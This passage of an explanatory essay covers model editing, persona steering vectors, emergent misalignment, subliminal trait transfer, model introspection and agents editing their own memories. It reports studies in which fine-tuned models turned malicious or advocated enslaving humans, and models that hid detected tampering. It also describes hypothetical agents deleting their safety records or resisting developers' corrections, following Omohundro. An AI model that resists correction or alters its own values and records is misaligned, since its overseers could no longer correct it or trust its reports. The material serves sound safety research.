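This approach has two advantages for limiting side effects. With a low enough learning rate, the model acted on a false fact only when the prompt contained it, so deleting the fact from the prompt undoes the edit. The method also preserved most of the model's ability to tell real people, places and things from fictional ones, which ordinary SDF weakened. However, the tests used fairly small models, and most of the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts.

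### Whether an edit has a right result

All of these experiments need a standard for what else should change when a belief is edited. Hase, Thomas Hofweber and colleagues argued in *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* (2024) that researchers don't have one. Editing a belief is a case of belief revision, which philosophers have studied for decades without agreeing on a general solution. Hase and colleagues argue that the correct result of an edit is undefined without a theory of how a rational agent should revise its beliefs.

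Suppose an edit makes a model believe that Sally Ride is Prince's sibling. If they are biological siblings, they share at least one parent. The model could change its belief about her mother, his mother or one of their fathers, and the edit doesn't determine which. Belief contraction leaves the same kind of choice. Many consequences of an edit are also only probable. Someone who grew up with a future astronaut might have been less likely to become a musician, but nobody knows by how much.

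Unlearning has a defined target, which is a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. The corresponding target for an edit would be a model trained on the data that would have existed if the new fact had been true. Deciding what that data would contain requires a theory of what else would have been different, and that theory is missing.

The objection doesn't excuse every failure, because researchers can show that an edit is bad without being able to say what a perfect one would be. Any reasonable theory requires a model to give the same answer about Prince and Prince Roger Nelson, and models edited with MEMIT did so in only 13 per cent of tests. No theory of rational belief could justify a model getting the developers of other Google products wrong after an edit about Chrome.

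The objection is strongest for distant consequences, and the way researchers handle them tends to confirm it. Slocum and colleagues recognised that if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of a year might change, or something else might keep it the same, so they wrote the consequences into their description of the invented world. This gives the judge something to mark against, but the test then measures agreement with the researchers' description. Huang and colleagues used rules and a language model to list which facts should change with each edit and which should not. When they audited a sample from three benchmarks, about one list in ten contained an error or a conflict.

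The evidence suggests that a model trained on enough documents may still not work out the consequences rationally by itself. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to attribute the false claims to well-known institutions, to invented ones or to nobody in particular. This made almost no difference to what the model came to believe, although a careful reader would want to know who was making the claim. Consistent and direct repetition mattered much more.

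A developer making a small edit can do without a general theory if she lists the consequences she wants. The courier firm could list the two addresses, the warnings and the delivery instructions that should change when the dog moves, then test each one. It would still have to choose which of the model's other beliefs to check for damage.

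## Changing character traits in a neural network

When the dog in Mill Lane moves next door, the courier firm can list most of the answers its model should change, but it can't make such a list for a character trait like sycophancy. A sycophantic model would agree with whatever a driver said, even if he claimed he could finish forty deliveries in an hour. The trait could affect almost any answer, so the firm can't correct it one fact at a time. Instead, it can look for a persona vector, a direction in the model's activations that tracks the trait, and push the activations along it.

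### Finding a direction and pushing along it

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Steering at the Source*. It uses five instructions that call for the trait, five that discourage it, and 20 questions likely to bring it out. The model answers every question under every instruction, which gives 200 answers. The researchers average its activations, *h*, over the answers in each group and subtract one average from the other:

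*v* = average *h* with the trait − average *h* without it

If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for sycophantic answers and (1, 2) for the rest, the persona vector would be (2, −1). Both groups answer the same questions, so the subject matter largely cancels out. To steer the model, a developer adds a multiple of the vector to the activations as the model works:

*h* becomes *h* + α*v*

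A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. An α of −0.5 moves activations of (3, 1) to (2, 1.5), halfway to the average without the trait.

A developer can steer at use by subtracting the vector every time the model writes an answer. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the trait returns when the steering stops. Preventative steering instead adds the unwanted trait during training. This can reduce how much of the trait the weights learn, because training changes them only as much as it must to fit the data. Suppose the firm trains its model on old chats in which dispatchers flattered the drivers, and fitting them takes 5 units of sycophancy. If the vector supplies 3 units, the weights have to supply only 2. The developer then removes the vector, and ideally only those 2 units remain.

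The original tests focused on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) report in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* that another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and that its scores agreed well with people's. Izawa and colleagues say that tests of steering mostly tried to weaken traits. Chen and Arditi later recommended the preventative method because it preserved scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. But Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that researchers had checked this recommendation only against measures of ability.

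### Traits that share a direction

Steering a model along one trait's direction can also change another trait, because the two directions may overlap. Suppose the directions for sycophancy and cheerfulness have a cosine of 0.4, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 would mean right angles. A push of 5 along the sycophancy direction then also moves the model 5 × 0.4 = 2 along the cheerfulness direction. The developer could cancel this by pushing 2 back along the cheerfulness direction, but that would also undo 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of the change in sycophancy, leaving 4.2.

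In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the overlaps between ten traits, two for each of the five dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality. Some overlaps were much larger than 0.4.

| Pair of traits | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.751 |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.635 |
| Nervous and careless | 0.601 |
| Calm and careless | −0.714 |

Feng and colleagues think these reflect stereotypes in the model's training text, such as the idea that calm people are reliable. They also describe the vectors as approximately orthogonal (nearly at right angles), which is hard to reconcile with a cosine of 0.751.

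Their behavioural evidence is more reassuring. With α at 2, the nervous vector raised the nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 but the carelessness score only from 2.8 to 18.2. If the two vectors are about equally long, a cosine of 0.601 means this also pushed the model about 1.2 along the careless direction. Yet a direct push of 1 with the careless vector raised carelessness to 83.8. The side effect was therefore much smaller than the overlap suggested. A cosine measures how far the activations move, and behaviour doesn't have to change in proportion.

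Steering can also affect behaviour that seems to have little to do with the trait. The unsteered model complied with 25.3 per cent of a set of harmful requests. Making it more inventive raised the rate to 29.8 per cent, and making it more conventional lowered the rate to 20.5 per cent.

### What else steering changes

Strong steering can make a model incoherent. Izawa and colleagues steered two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, towards and away from six traits. Strengthening a trait made the writing incoherent sooner than weakening it did. For every trait except hallucination, MMLU scores stayed within 0.5 per cent of normal even after the writing became incoherent.

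Izawa and colleagues blame the place where developers usually apply the push, a running total that every layer reads and adds to, because it also carries information unrelated to the trait. They traced the traits to three attention heads in one layer of each model. An attention head is a part of a layer that carries information between tokens. When they steered only those heads, the smaller model could reach an average humour score of 60.7 while remaining coherent, compared with 17.8 by the usual method. Steering the heads gave the best results in 20 of 24 comparisons. In larger models, however, they found such heads in several layers.

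Some traits barely respond to steering. Subbiah and colleagues tried to steer models toward 36 features of writing style. Bullet points and a formal tone were easy to produce, but rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. The researchers suggest that steering works best for features that affect a whole text, whereas rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines. Many vectors also worked less well when the models wrote summaries or emails instead of answering the short questions used to create the vectors. Combining vectors weakened the traits further, even when the researchers first removed the overlaps between the vectors.

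Tang and colleagues checked whether preventative steering had side effects on safety. They trained three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination, with and without the vector. The table shows the trait scores after training with the strongest steering. Without steering, the scores were between 89 and 100. The last column shows how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test.

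| Training data and model | Trait score with steering | Harmful requests fulfilled, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama 8B | 94.6 | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Hallucination, Qwen 7B | 77.3 | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Hallucination, Qwen 14B | 70.0 | 91.2% → 6.3% |
| Sycophancy, Llama 8B | 27.9 | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen 7B | 59.8 | 20% → 14% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen 14B | 76.4 | 48% → 48% |

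Safety mostly improved, but the hallucination vector had a much larger effect on compliance with harmful requests than on hallucination. This is probably because training on the hallucination data made the models far more compliant, and steering prevented much of that increase. The sycophancy results were mixed. Llama became slightly worse on HarmBench and slightly better on another safety test, XSTest. The larger Qwen model didn't change on HarmBench, but it fulfilled 59 per cent of the unsafe requests on XSTest, up from 42 per cent. None of these changes showed up in the MMLU or coherence scores. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

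### A map instead of a slider

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, think persona vectors are more useful for mapping which traits a model already has, could easily acquire, or resists than for turning traits up or down, the use people often describe. They tested 53 traits in two models and sorted them into three groups. A natural trait scores at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gains at most 10 points from it. A steerable trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10. The rest are intractable, either because steering barely moves them or because the model won't produce the examples needed to find a vector.

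In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was intractable. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. The traits that steering increased most were generally ones that training discourages, such as exaggeration and sycophancy. Steering would therefore barely change how resourceful a model is, but could make it exaggerate much more.

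The map also helped predict what happened when Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards two traits at once. They tried all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In 40 pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than they had alone, and in all 40, both traits were steerable rather than natural. But only three of the 19 traits were natural, so this pattern may not hold for natural traits in general.

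A trait that is hard to elicit may still be present. The other model, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write the evil answers needed to find a vector. Zeng and colleagues found one in a version that someone else had trained to be less scrupulous, then added it to the original. The original's average score for evil reached 61.6, although it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was heading towards something harmful and then changed course. The researchers didn't test random vectors of the same size, so they can't rule out that a large enough vector in some other direction would have had a similar effect.

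### Bad code and a bad character

A model's character can also change without anyone intending it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then became malicious on subjects unrelated to programming, and sometimes advocated enslaving humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Betley's group also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with the requests rewritten to ask for it for teaching purposes. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the misalignment. A plausible explanation is that the model learns what sort of assistant would give such an answer. An assistant would have to be malicious to secretly give a customer unsafe code, but not to provide it for a lesson when asked.

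Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and also found it in models trained on bad advice about health, law, money, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because a person checking the data is less likely to notice subtle errors.

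To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many simpler directions called features. Of 2.1 million features, they tested the 1,000 whose activation had increased most and found ten with a particularly strong influence on misalignment. The strongest responded to text associated with toxic characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned models away from it made them behave better. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the reasoning of some reasoning models rewarded for bad answers.

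Another explanation is that the new training wears away the old safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 study of insecure code, argues that the new training erodes the internal structures behind a model's alignment, and that this is why the damage spreads beyond code. This may be part of the cause, but Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment when they used the bad advice to train a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. That version had not been broadly malicious beforehand.

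Removing the content a model learned from bad data may not remove the disposition it learned, because the two can exist separately. Steering alone can make a model malicious without teaching it any insecure code. A developer could also suppress the insecure code and leave the malice, which a test of the model's code alone wouldn't reveal. The malice resembles a derived capability, and retraining without the examples would remove it along with the insecure code, unless other data taught the same character.

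### Owls in a list of numbers

Someone could find the bad code behind emergent misalignment by reading the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) describe a case where reading the data doesn't help, in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain sequence, then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no comparable effect. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning.

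Misalignment spread in the same way. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it write number sequences, and removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining sequences gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of aligned teachers. The researchers also had the same teacher write out solutions to school mathematics problems, and kept only correct solutions that another model judged harmless. A student trained on these still gave misaligned answers about 8 per cent of the time.

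The trait usually passed only between models that had started training from the same weights. This is evidence against a code hidden in the numbers, because a code should work for any model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, and an OpenAI developer has reportedly said that they share a starting point. Showing a model the numbers in its prompt, without training on them, had no effect.

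A very small model illustrates how this happens. Suppose its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and the teacher and student both start with weights of (0, 0). Let the input (0.6, 0.8) stand for a question about owls, with a higher output meaning more enthusiasm. Training on that question moves the teacher's weights to (0.3, 0.4), so its output becomes 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. The student is trained only to match the teacher's output of 0.3 for a different input, (1, 0). This moves the student's weights to (0.3, 0), and its output for the owl question rises from 0 to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

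The student acquires part of the trait because the two inputs use the same weight. If it had copied the teacher on (0.8, −0.6), it would have learned nothing about owls, since the teacher's output for that input is still 0. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for two networks that start from the same weights. If the teacher has taken one small training step, then one small step of imitation on any data moves the student at least partly in the direction of the teacher's change, unless the two directions are exactly at right angles. The theorem doesn't establish how much of the trait will pass, and ordinary training takes many steps, so the experiments are needed to show that the effect can be large.

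The student's training data never mentions owls, so deleting mentions of them would not remove the preference. To remove it by retraining, a developer would have to know that the numbers came from a model that loves owls and leave them out. Cloud and colleagues therefore recommend tracking which models produced which data. This record would do much the same for a model's weights as a provenance graph does for an agent's memory store.

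Subliminal learning also limits the use of distillation for unlearning. Lee and colleagues started their student models from random weights. Starting the student from the same model as the teacher would take less compute, but Cloud and colleagues warn that the method might then fail.

### Reversing the change

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned model on 200 examples of good behaviour, after which it showed no misalignment in their tests. Good examples on unrelated subjects could work too.

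Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reproduced emergent misalignment in four openly available models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, the models gave misaligned answers to between 17 and 35 per cent of test questions. Steering along a single feature could reduce this to about 1 per cent. Steering a well-behaved model the other way along one feature made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, more than any of the harmful training had. Steering along randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so these changes weren't just the result of disturbing the model.

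However, the feature that best causes misalignment isn't always the best one for removing it. In two of the four models, steering away from the strongest feature failed to correct the misalignment consistently across subjects. Vetter and colleagues suggest that a feature works as a remedy only if it matches the way that model went wrong. A developer would therefore have to test the remedy on each model.

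A model whose trait change has been reversed may still differ from one that never changed. A low misalignment score reflects only how the model answers the test questions, and Lee and colleagues found that models with nearly identical answers could still differ in how fast they relearned a lost ability. Cloud and colleagues leave open whether training on harmless data can reverse subliminal learning at all.

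It is also uncertain how often ordinary data would cause emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Wang and colleagues also found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent.

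One possible reason is that model-written data carries traits subliminally. Cloud and colleagues suggest that this explains some earlier cases of emergent misalignment, but it can't easily explain all of them. In Vetter's experiments, the model-written answers also affected models that hadn't written them. Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment through reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for its own answers and has no misaligned teacher to copy. The question-and-answer format may matter more, because it shows the model how an assistant behaves, whereas a story about a villain doesn't suggest that the assistant is one.

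### Whether a trait is in one place

These results somewhat support the view that a trait is compact and therefore correctable. A few attention heads can control humour, one feature out of millions can make a model malicious, and 200 training examples can make it behave well again. If a trait consisted of thousands of separate habits, such small interventions probably could not change so many answers at once.

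The opposite view is that a trait is spread through everything a model has learned. This would explain why the hallucination vector affects refusals, why traits overlap as they do in human stereotypes, and why a preference for owls affects the lists of numbers a model generates. There may also be no single "bad character" to remove, since Vetter and colleagues found several features in one model that each produced a different kind of misalignment, including delusions of grandeur and rigid views about how men and women should behave.

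The two views conflict less than they seem to, because what can control a trait and where it is stored are separate questions. Steering experiments show that a small change can be enough to control a trait, but not that the trait is stored where the change is made. Editing facts raised the same difficulty, since changing any of several layers could override a fact. A direction in the activations may summarise the effects of weights throughout the network, and steering along it doesn't change those weights.

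The compact view is therefore more convincing for control than for erasure. If the courier firm only wants its model to stop flattering drivers, it may be enough to find a direction that works and test for side effects. If the firm wants the model to be as it would have been without the flattering chats, a low sycophancy score is weak evidence of success. The firm could also have the corrected model write lists of numbers, then train a fresh copy of the original model on them. If that copy became more sycophantic than one trained on numbers from the original, the corrected model's weights would still contain some of the chats' effect.

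## Checking an edit, and the agent that edits itself

The courier firm kept the original model, so it can compare the corrected one with it. After an edit, the bitten man would have no earlier version of himself to compare with, and an agent that rewrites its own memory store may not have one either. If the edit goes wrong, the mind that should notice the mistake is the one the edit changed. Psychologists have studied a mild version of this problem by giving people false records of their own opinions. AI researchers have studied another version by changing a language model's activations and testing whether it detects the change.

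### Defending opinions one never expressed

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They sometimes then presented the rejected face as the one the person had chosen. Participants often failed to notice the switch, and readily explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness.

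Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the trick on moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some of the statements were on a paper slip lightly glued to the first page, covering statements that said the opposite. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and came off the page. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The participants then read out and explained three of their answers, including two that the trick had reversed.

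Participants corrected only 47 per cent of the reversed answers, even counting those who said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. More than two-thirds of them accepted at least one reversal. Three raters, who did not know the original answers, read transcripts of the explanations and agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued clearly against their own original view at least once. Participants missed a smaller share of the reversals when they had chosen an extreme end of the scale, but still missed 31 per cent.

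The researchers had changed only a sheet of paper. The participants still had their original opinions and had given their answers moments earlier, so they had more information to check against than someone whose memory had changed.

However, people who accept a false answer aloud may still have registered that something was wrong. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), people in Argentina were less confident about altered answers even when they had not detected the alteration. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports evidence of covert detection from people's pupils and behaviour. Trust also affects whether people report a mismatch. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025), participants did so more often when the experimenter seemed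 unreliable. Anyone checking an edit should therefore measure hesitation and confidence as well as what the person says, and shouldn't begin by vouching for the edit.

### When a false answer becomes a real opinion

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether the effect lasts. They had 140 people mark their agreement with 12 political statements on a tablet, using a line from 0 to 100. The tablet moved two of each person's answers across the midpoint, and the participants then went over these and two unaltered answers with an experimenter. They accepted 52 per cent of the altered answers. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later and after about a week.

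| Original answer | On the opposite side minutes later | On the opposite side a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the person accepted it | 73% | 41% |
| Altered, and the person corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% |

The 41 per cent figure probably overstates the effect, because people mostly accepted alterations to opinions they had been less sure of, and weak opinions may drift anyway. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer, because the answers to alter were chosen at random. Within minutes, altered answers had moved an average of 12.8 points further from the original than unaltered ones, and after a week the difference was 4.6 points. That is a small change, but it came from one short conversation in which nobody argued for the other side.

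Half the participants also had to give reasons for their answers. Soon afterwards, opinions had shifted more in accepted trials than in corrected ones, by about 17 points if people had only confirmed the answer and by about 26 if they had argued for it. A second experiment with 232 people replicated these findings. In the firefighter studies, explaining a pattern also tended to strengthen belief in it. Asking an edited person to justify a new opinion may therefore strengthen that opinion, so it is better to run the other tests first.

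The effect may not extend to what people later do. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reported that participants in a Swedish election survey detected no more than 22 per cent of altered replies. The study also found changes in how people intended to vote, but Rieznik and colleagues found no such changes in Argentina.

### Whether a language model notices a change

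Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first released its experiments on this question in 2025. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) made a vector for a word such as "bread" by subtracting a model's average activations for other words from its activations for that one, much as others make persona vectors. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. He counted a trial as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word.

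The most successful models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. Anthropic's publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials with no injection. The vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions where the right answer was "no", so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain its successes. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model said that the ocean remained calm but denied detecting anything.

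The model had also been told what to look for, and an edited agent often won't be. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

Another of his experiments closely resembles choice blindness. He asked the model which word came to mind as it read a sentence, but supplied the answer himself, for example "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to give that word. It usually said the word was an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, it was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. Injecting the concept after the answer did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to check a record of its behaviour against its earlier activations. This is a useful safeguard, but someone who can change both the record and the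 activations can defeat it.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54 per cent of coherent trials and Llama in 32 per cent, again with no false alarms. But neither model named the right concept in more than 14 per cent of trials at any layer. "Apple" made up 75 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify it.

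Their other controls suggest that some of these detections weren't real. At many layers, the models answered "yes" just as often when asked whether someone had injected a thought into a different model. Even at one of the better settings, an injection led Qwen to say in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. But at those settings it reported injections into itself more often than it gave any of these false answers, so a general shift towards "yes" doesn't explain the whole effect. In small models, it may. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that such a shift accounted for all of the effect in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

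A model may also detect more than it reports. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues removed the activation direction that makes Google's Gemma 3 refuse requests. Its detection of injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. They suspect that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied an injection in its answers although its middle layers showed clear signs of detecting it. Giving it accurate information about how AI introspection works raised its sensitivity from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, with hardly any more false alarms. Training can also help. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), Fonseca Rivera used it to raise the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 0.4 to 85 per cent.

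Gemma's figures show how little a model's own report is worth as a check. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone has injected a concept. If the ordinary model answers "no", the chance falls only to about 47 per cent:

0.5 × 0.892 / (0.5 × 0.892 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

With the refusal direction removed, a "no" from the model lowers the chance of tampering to 28 per cent. But if one session in a hundred involves tampering, a "yes" from this version is right only about 8 per cent of the time, because false alarms greatly outnumber real detections.

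Detecting a lasting edit may be harder still. An injected vector disturbs an otherwise unchanged network, which creates a mismatch to notice. But a network with edited weights computes the new answer in the normal way, and deleting an entry from a memory store leaves no trace in the activations. Most of the models that Slocum and colleagues trained on invented documents kept the false belief even when told about it.

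### What can go wrong when an agent edits itself

Suppose the courier agent tidies its own memory. It deletes the report of the bite because the entry is a year old, but keeps the rule against delivering on foot in Mill Lane. A month later it finds that the rule has no stated reason and adds ten minutes a day to the route. It deletes the rule too, and another driver gets bitten. Each deletion was reasonable given what the agent could see at the time. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) suggests giving agents records of undesirable actions as warnings, so that they can recognise when they are starting to do something similar. This works only if the warning stays attached to the precaution it explains.

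An agent may also invent a reason to fill the gap. If the bitten man forgot the bite but still crossed the street to avoid dogs, he might tell a friend that he prefers the shady side. Nothing in his memory would contradict this, and the choice-blindness results suggest that defending it could make him believe it more firmly. A software agent could save its invented reason as a new memory, which would later look as reliable as any other entry.

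Evidence outside the agent can contradict the edit. The man would still have a scar on his hand and a bill from the clinic, and the courier agent might receive a letter from the driver's insurer. An agent might then reject true evidence or stop trusting its other memories. It might also accept the evidence and save it, which would undo the edit, much as some agents recovered a deleted secret and stored it again. Someone who knew that the man had lost an afternoon could also exploit the gap by telling him almost anything about it.

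The most serious danger is that an agent removes the values it would need to judge the edit. Suppose the courier agent counts each delivery as plus 1 and each injury to a driver as minus 100. It considers an edit that would make it ignore injuries, allowing five more deliveries a day but causing one more injury every ten days. By its present values, the edit gains 5 points a day and loses 10, so the agent should reject it. If it makes the edit anyway and later reviews the results, it will count only the extra deliveries and conclude that the edit was a success.

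### Why an agent might protect its goals

In his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro used this asymmetry to argue that agents will tend to protect their goals from change. An agent that chooses actions by their expected results will use its current goals to judge a proposed new one. The new goal would usually lead its future self to do things the agent now considers worse, so the agent has a reason to prevent the change. His example is an agent that loves books and would therefore resist becoming one that enjoys burning them. He allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that has preferences about what its own goals should be.

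The bitten man could be such an exception. He might think his caution is excessive and want less of it, and an edit that reduced it would then serve his present values.

The tendency Omohundro describes offers limited protection against bad self-editing, because an agent can resist only the changes to its goals that it foresees. The courier agent might delete old accident reports to save space and become less careful about drivers' safety, without considering that the deletion could change its goals. The tendency would also protect bad goals as firmly as good ones. If the agent already ignored injuries, it would have the same reason to resist a developer who tried to correct it.

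### Resolving never to redact

A person might avoid these dangers by deciding never to remove a memory. One contributor defended that policy in *Eternal Sunshine of the Rational Mind*, a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. He did not want to wonder whether something had happened to him that he had since erased. If the technology existed, he argued, nobody could rule this out by searching his own memory. He could be reassured only by believing that he was not the kind of person who would tamper with it.

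He compared this to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A player can take a closed box alone or take it along with another box containing a thousand dollars. Before the player chooses, a very reliable predictor puts a million dollars in the closed box only if he foresees that the player will take it alone. The player therefore benefits from being the kind of person who takes one box. In the same way, the contributor thought the peace of mind would come from being the kind of person who doesn't redact, rather than from any particular refusal to redact.

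Another contributor asked the man who had made the resolution how he would know that he hadn't erased both an event and the memory of erasing it. He conceded that he wouldn't, and called his resolution a limited defence. The comparison with Newcomb's problem is weakest here, because the predictor knows what the player is like, while the man has to judge his past conduct from memories that he might have edited. The resolution also gives him no evidence about the years before he made it. It does make a later redaction less likely, which gives him some reason for confidence, though the same contributor pointed out that discovering a redaction would be more upsetting if his commitment were firmer.

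Some people replied that ordinary forgetting already does what he wanted to avoid. We lose most of an uneventful day, and recalling what we keep may change it. He answered that people would choose to redact precisely the things they can't forget, which are probably important. That seems right, because deliberate redaction would concentrate the gaps where a person most wanted not to look, instead of scattering them as ordinary forgetting does.

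The harder case for him was someone who remembers months or years of torture. The contributor who raised it suggested that they could erase the memories but keep a written record, so that the missing information wouldn't torment them. Others replied that even terrible memories are valuable experience unless they cause PTSD, and that in PTSD it helps more to separate the memory from the trauma than to forget it. But the written record largely meets the original objection, which was that people wouldn't know whether they had redacted anything. Resolving never to redact in secret would give most of the same protection and still allow relief in the worst cases.

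### Who should control an agent's memories

DeChant argues that users should be able to read, add and delete an AI agent's episodic memories, and that developers should store these memories in a form that people can separate from the rest of the system. He also argues that the agent should not be able to change its memories once it has written them. If its reward depends on a report it makes from memory, it might find that it can score better by altering the memory than by doing better work.

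This would prevent the courier agent from quietly discarding its accident reports. It wouldn't ensure that the reports were accurate, because the agent still writes them. It would also rule out memory systems that let a language model decide what to update or delete, unless a user approved each change.

Two of DeChant's proposals also conflict with each other. He wants users to have complete control over what an agent retains, but he also suggests that companies and governments could inspect agents' memories to check that nobody is misusing the agents. A user who misused an agent could delete the evidence. One way to reconcile the two proposals is to let users delete an entry's content while the system logs each deletion in a record that neither they nor the agent can alter.

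### A procedure for checking an edit

A developer can guard against most of these problems by taking the following steps in order:

1. Save a copy of the weights and the memory store where the agent can't reach it.
2. Write down the intended result, including what should change and what should stay the same. People who wait until afterwards may accept whatever happened as what they wanted.
3. Make the edit, and change nothing else at the same time.
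4. Test the target and things far from it. This includes trying to recover the removed item, comparing the agent with a retrained reference if one is available, and looking for ripple effects in related and apparently unrelated answers.
5. Have an unedited judge compare answers from the two versions without knowing which is which.
6. Keep a sealed note of what the edit removed and why. The people responsible for the agent should be able to read it, but the agent should not.
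7. Restore the saved copy if the edit fails the tests or causes trouble later.

The saved copy can judge an edit to a fact, such as a driver's address. It is a poor judge of a correction to the agent's values, because it would apply the values the developer is trying to correct. For such a correction, a person or a separately trained model should do the comparison, using the intended result from step 2.

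Restoring the copy also discards whatever the agent has learned since the edit. The firm could add the later entries back, but it would first have to check which ones the bad edit had influenced. If the edit deleted information for privacy, the firm has to destroy the copy after testing, and the sealed note should record only the kind of information deleted and the date.

The first and last steps can't be done with a brain. Step 3 is difficult because a drug affects more than one memory, and the person goes on having new experiences. Step 4 is possible only for a sample of memories, and recalling them for the test might change them. The man has no unedited self to judge the edit, but his family could compare him with how he used to be. He could also record interviews and rate his own traits before the procedure.

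He can still write down what he wants from the edit and leave a doctor or a friend a sealed account of what he is giving up. He would have to decide beforehand who may open it and when, because afterwards he might not know it exists.

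## Identity, authenticity and consent

Suppose the bitten man has the procedure and it works. He loses his memory of the afternoon and nothing else, his family find him unchanged, and the friend who holds his sealed account never has to open it. Some philosophers think that even this edit could wrong him, either because he is no longer quite the same person or because he now has a false picture of his own life.

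"Identity" can mean numerical identity or narrative identity. Numerical identity concerns whether someone today and someone last year are one and the same person. Narrative identity is the story a person tells himself about how he came to be who he is and where he is going. A man who learns at forty that he was adopted is numerically the same man, but he may have to rewrite much of his story.

### How much of a person survives

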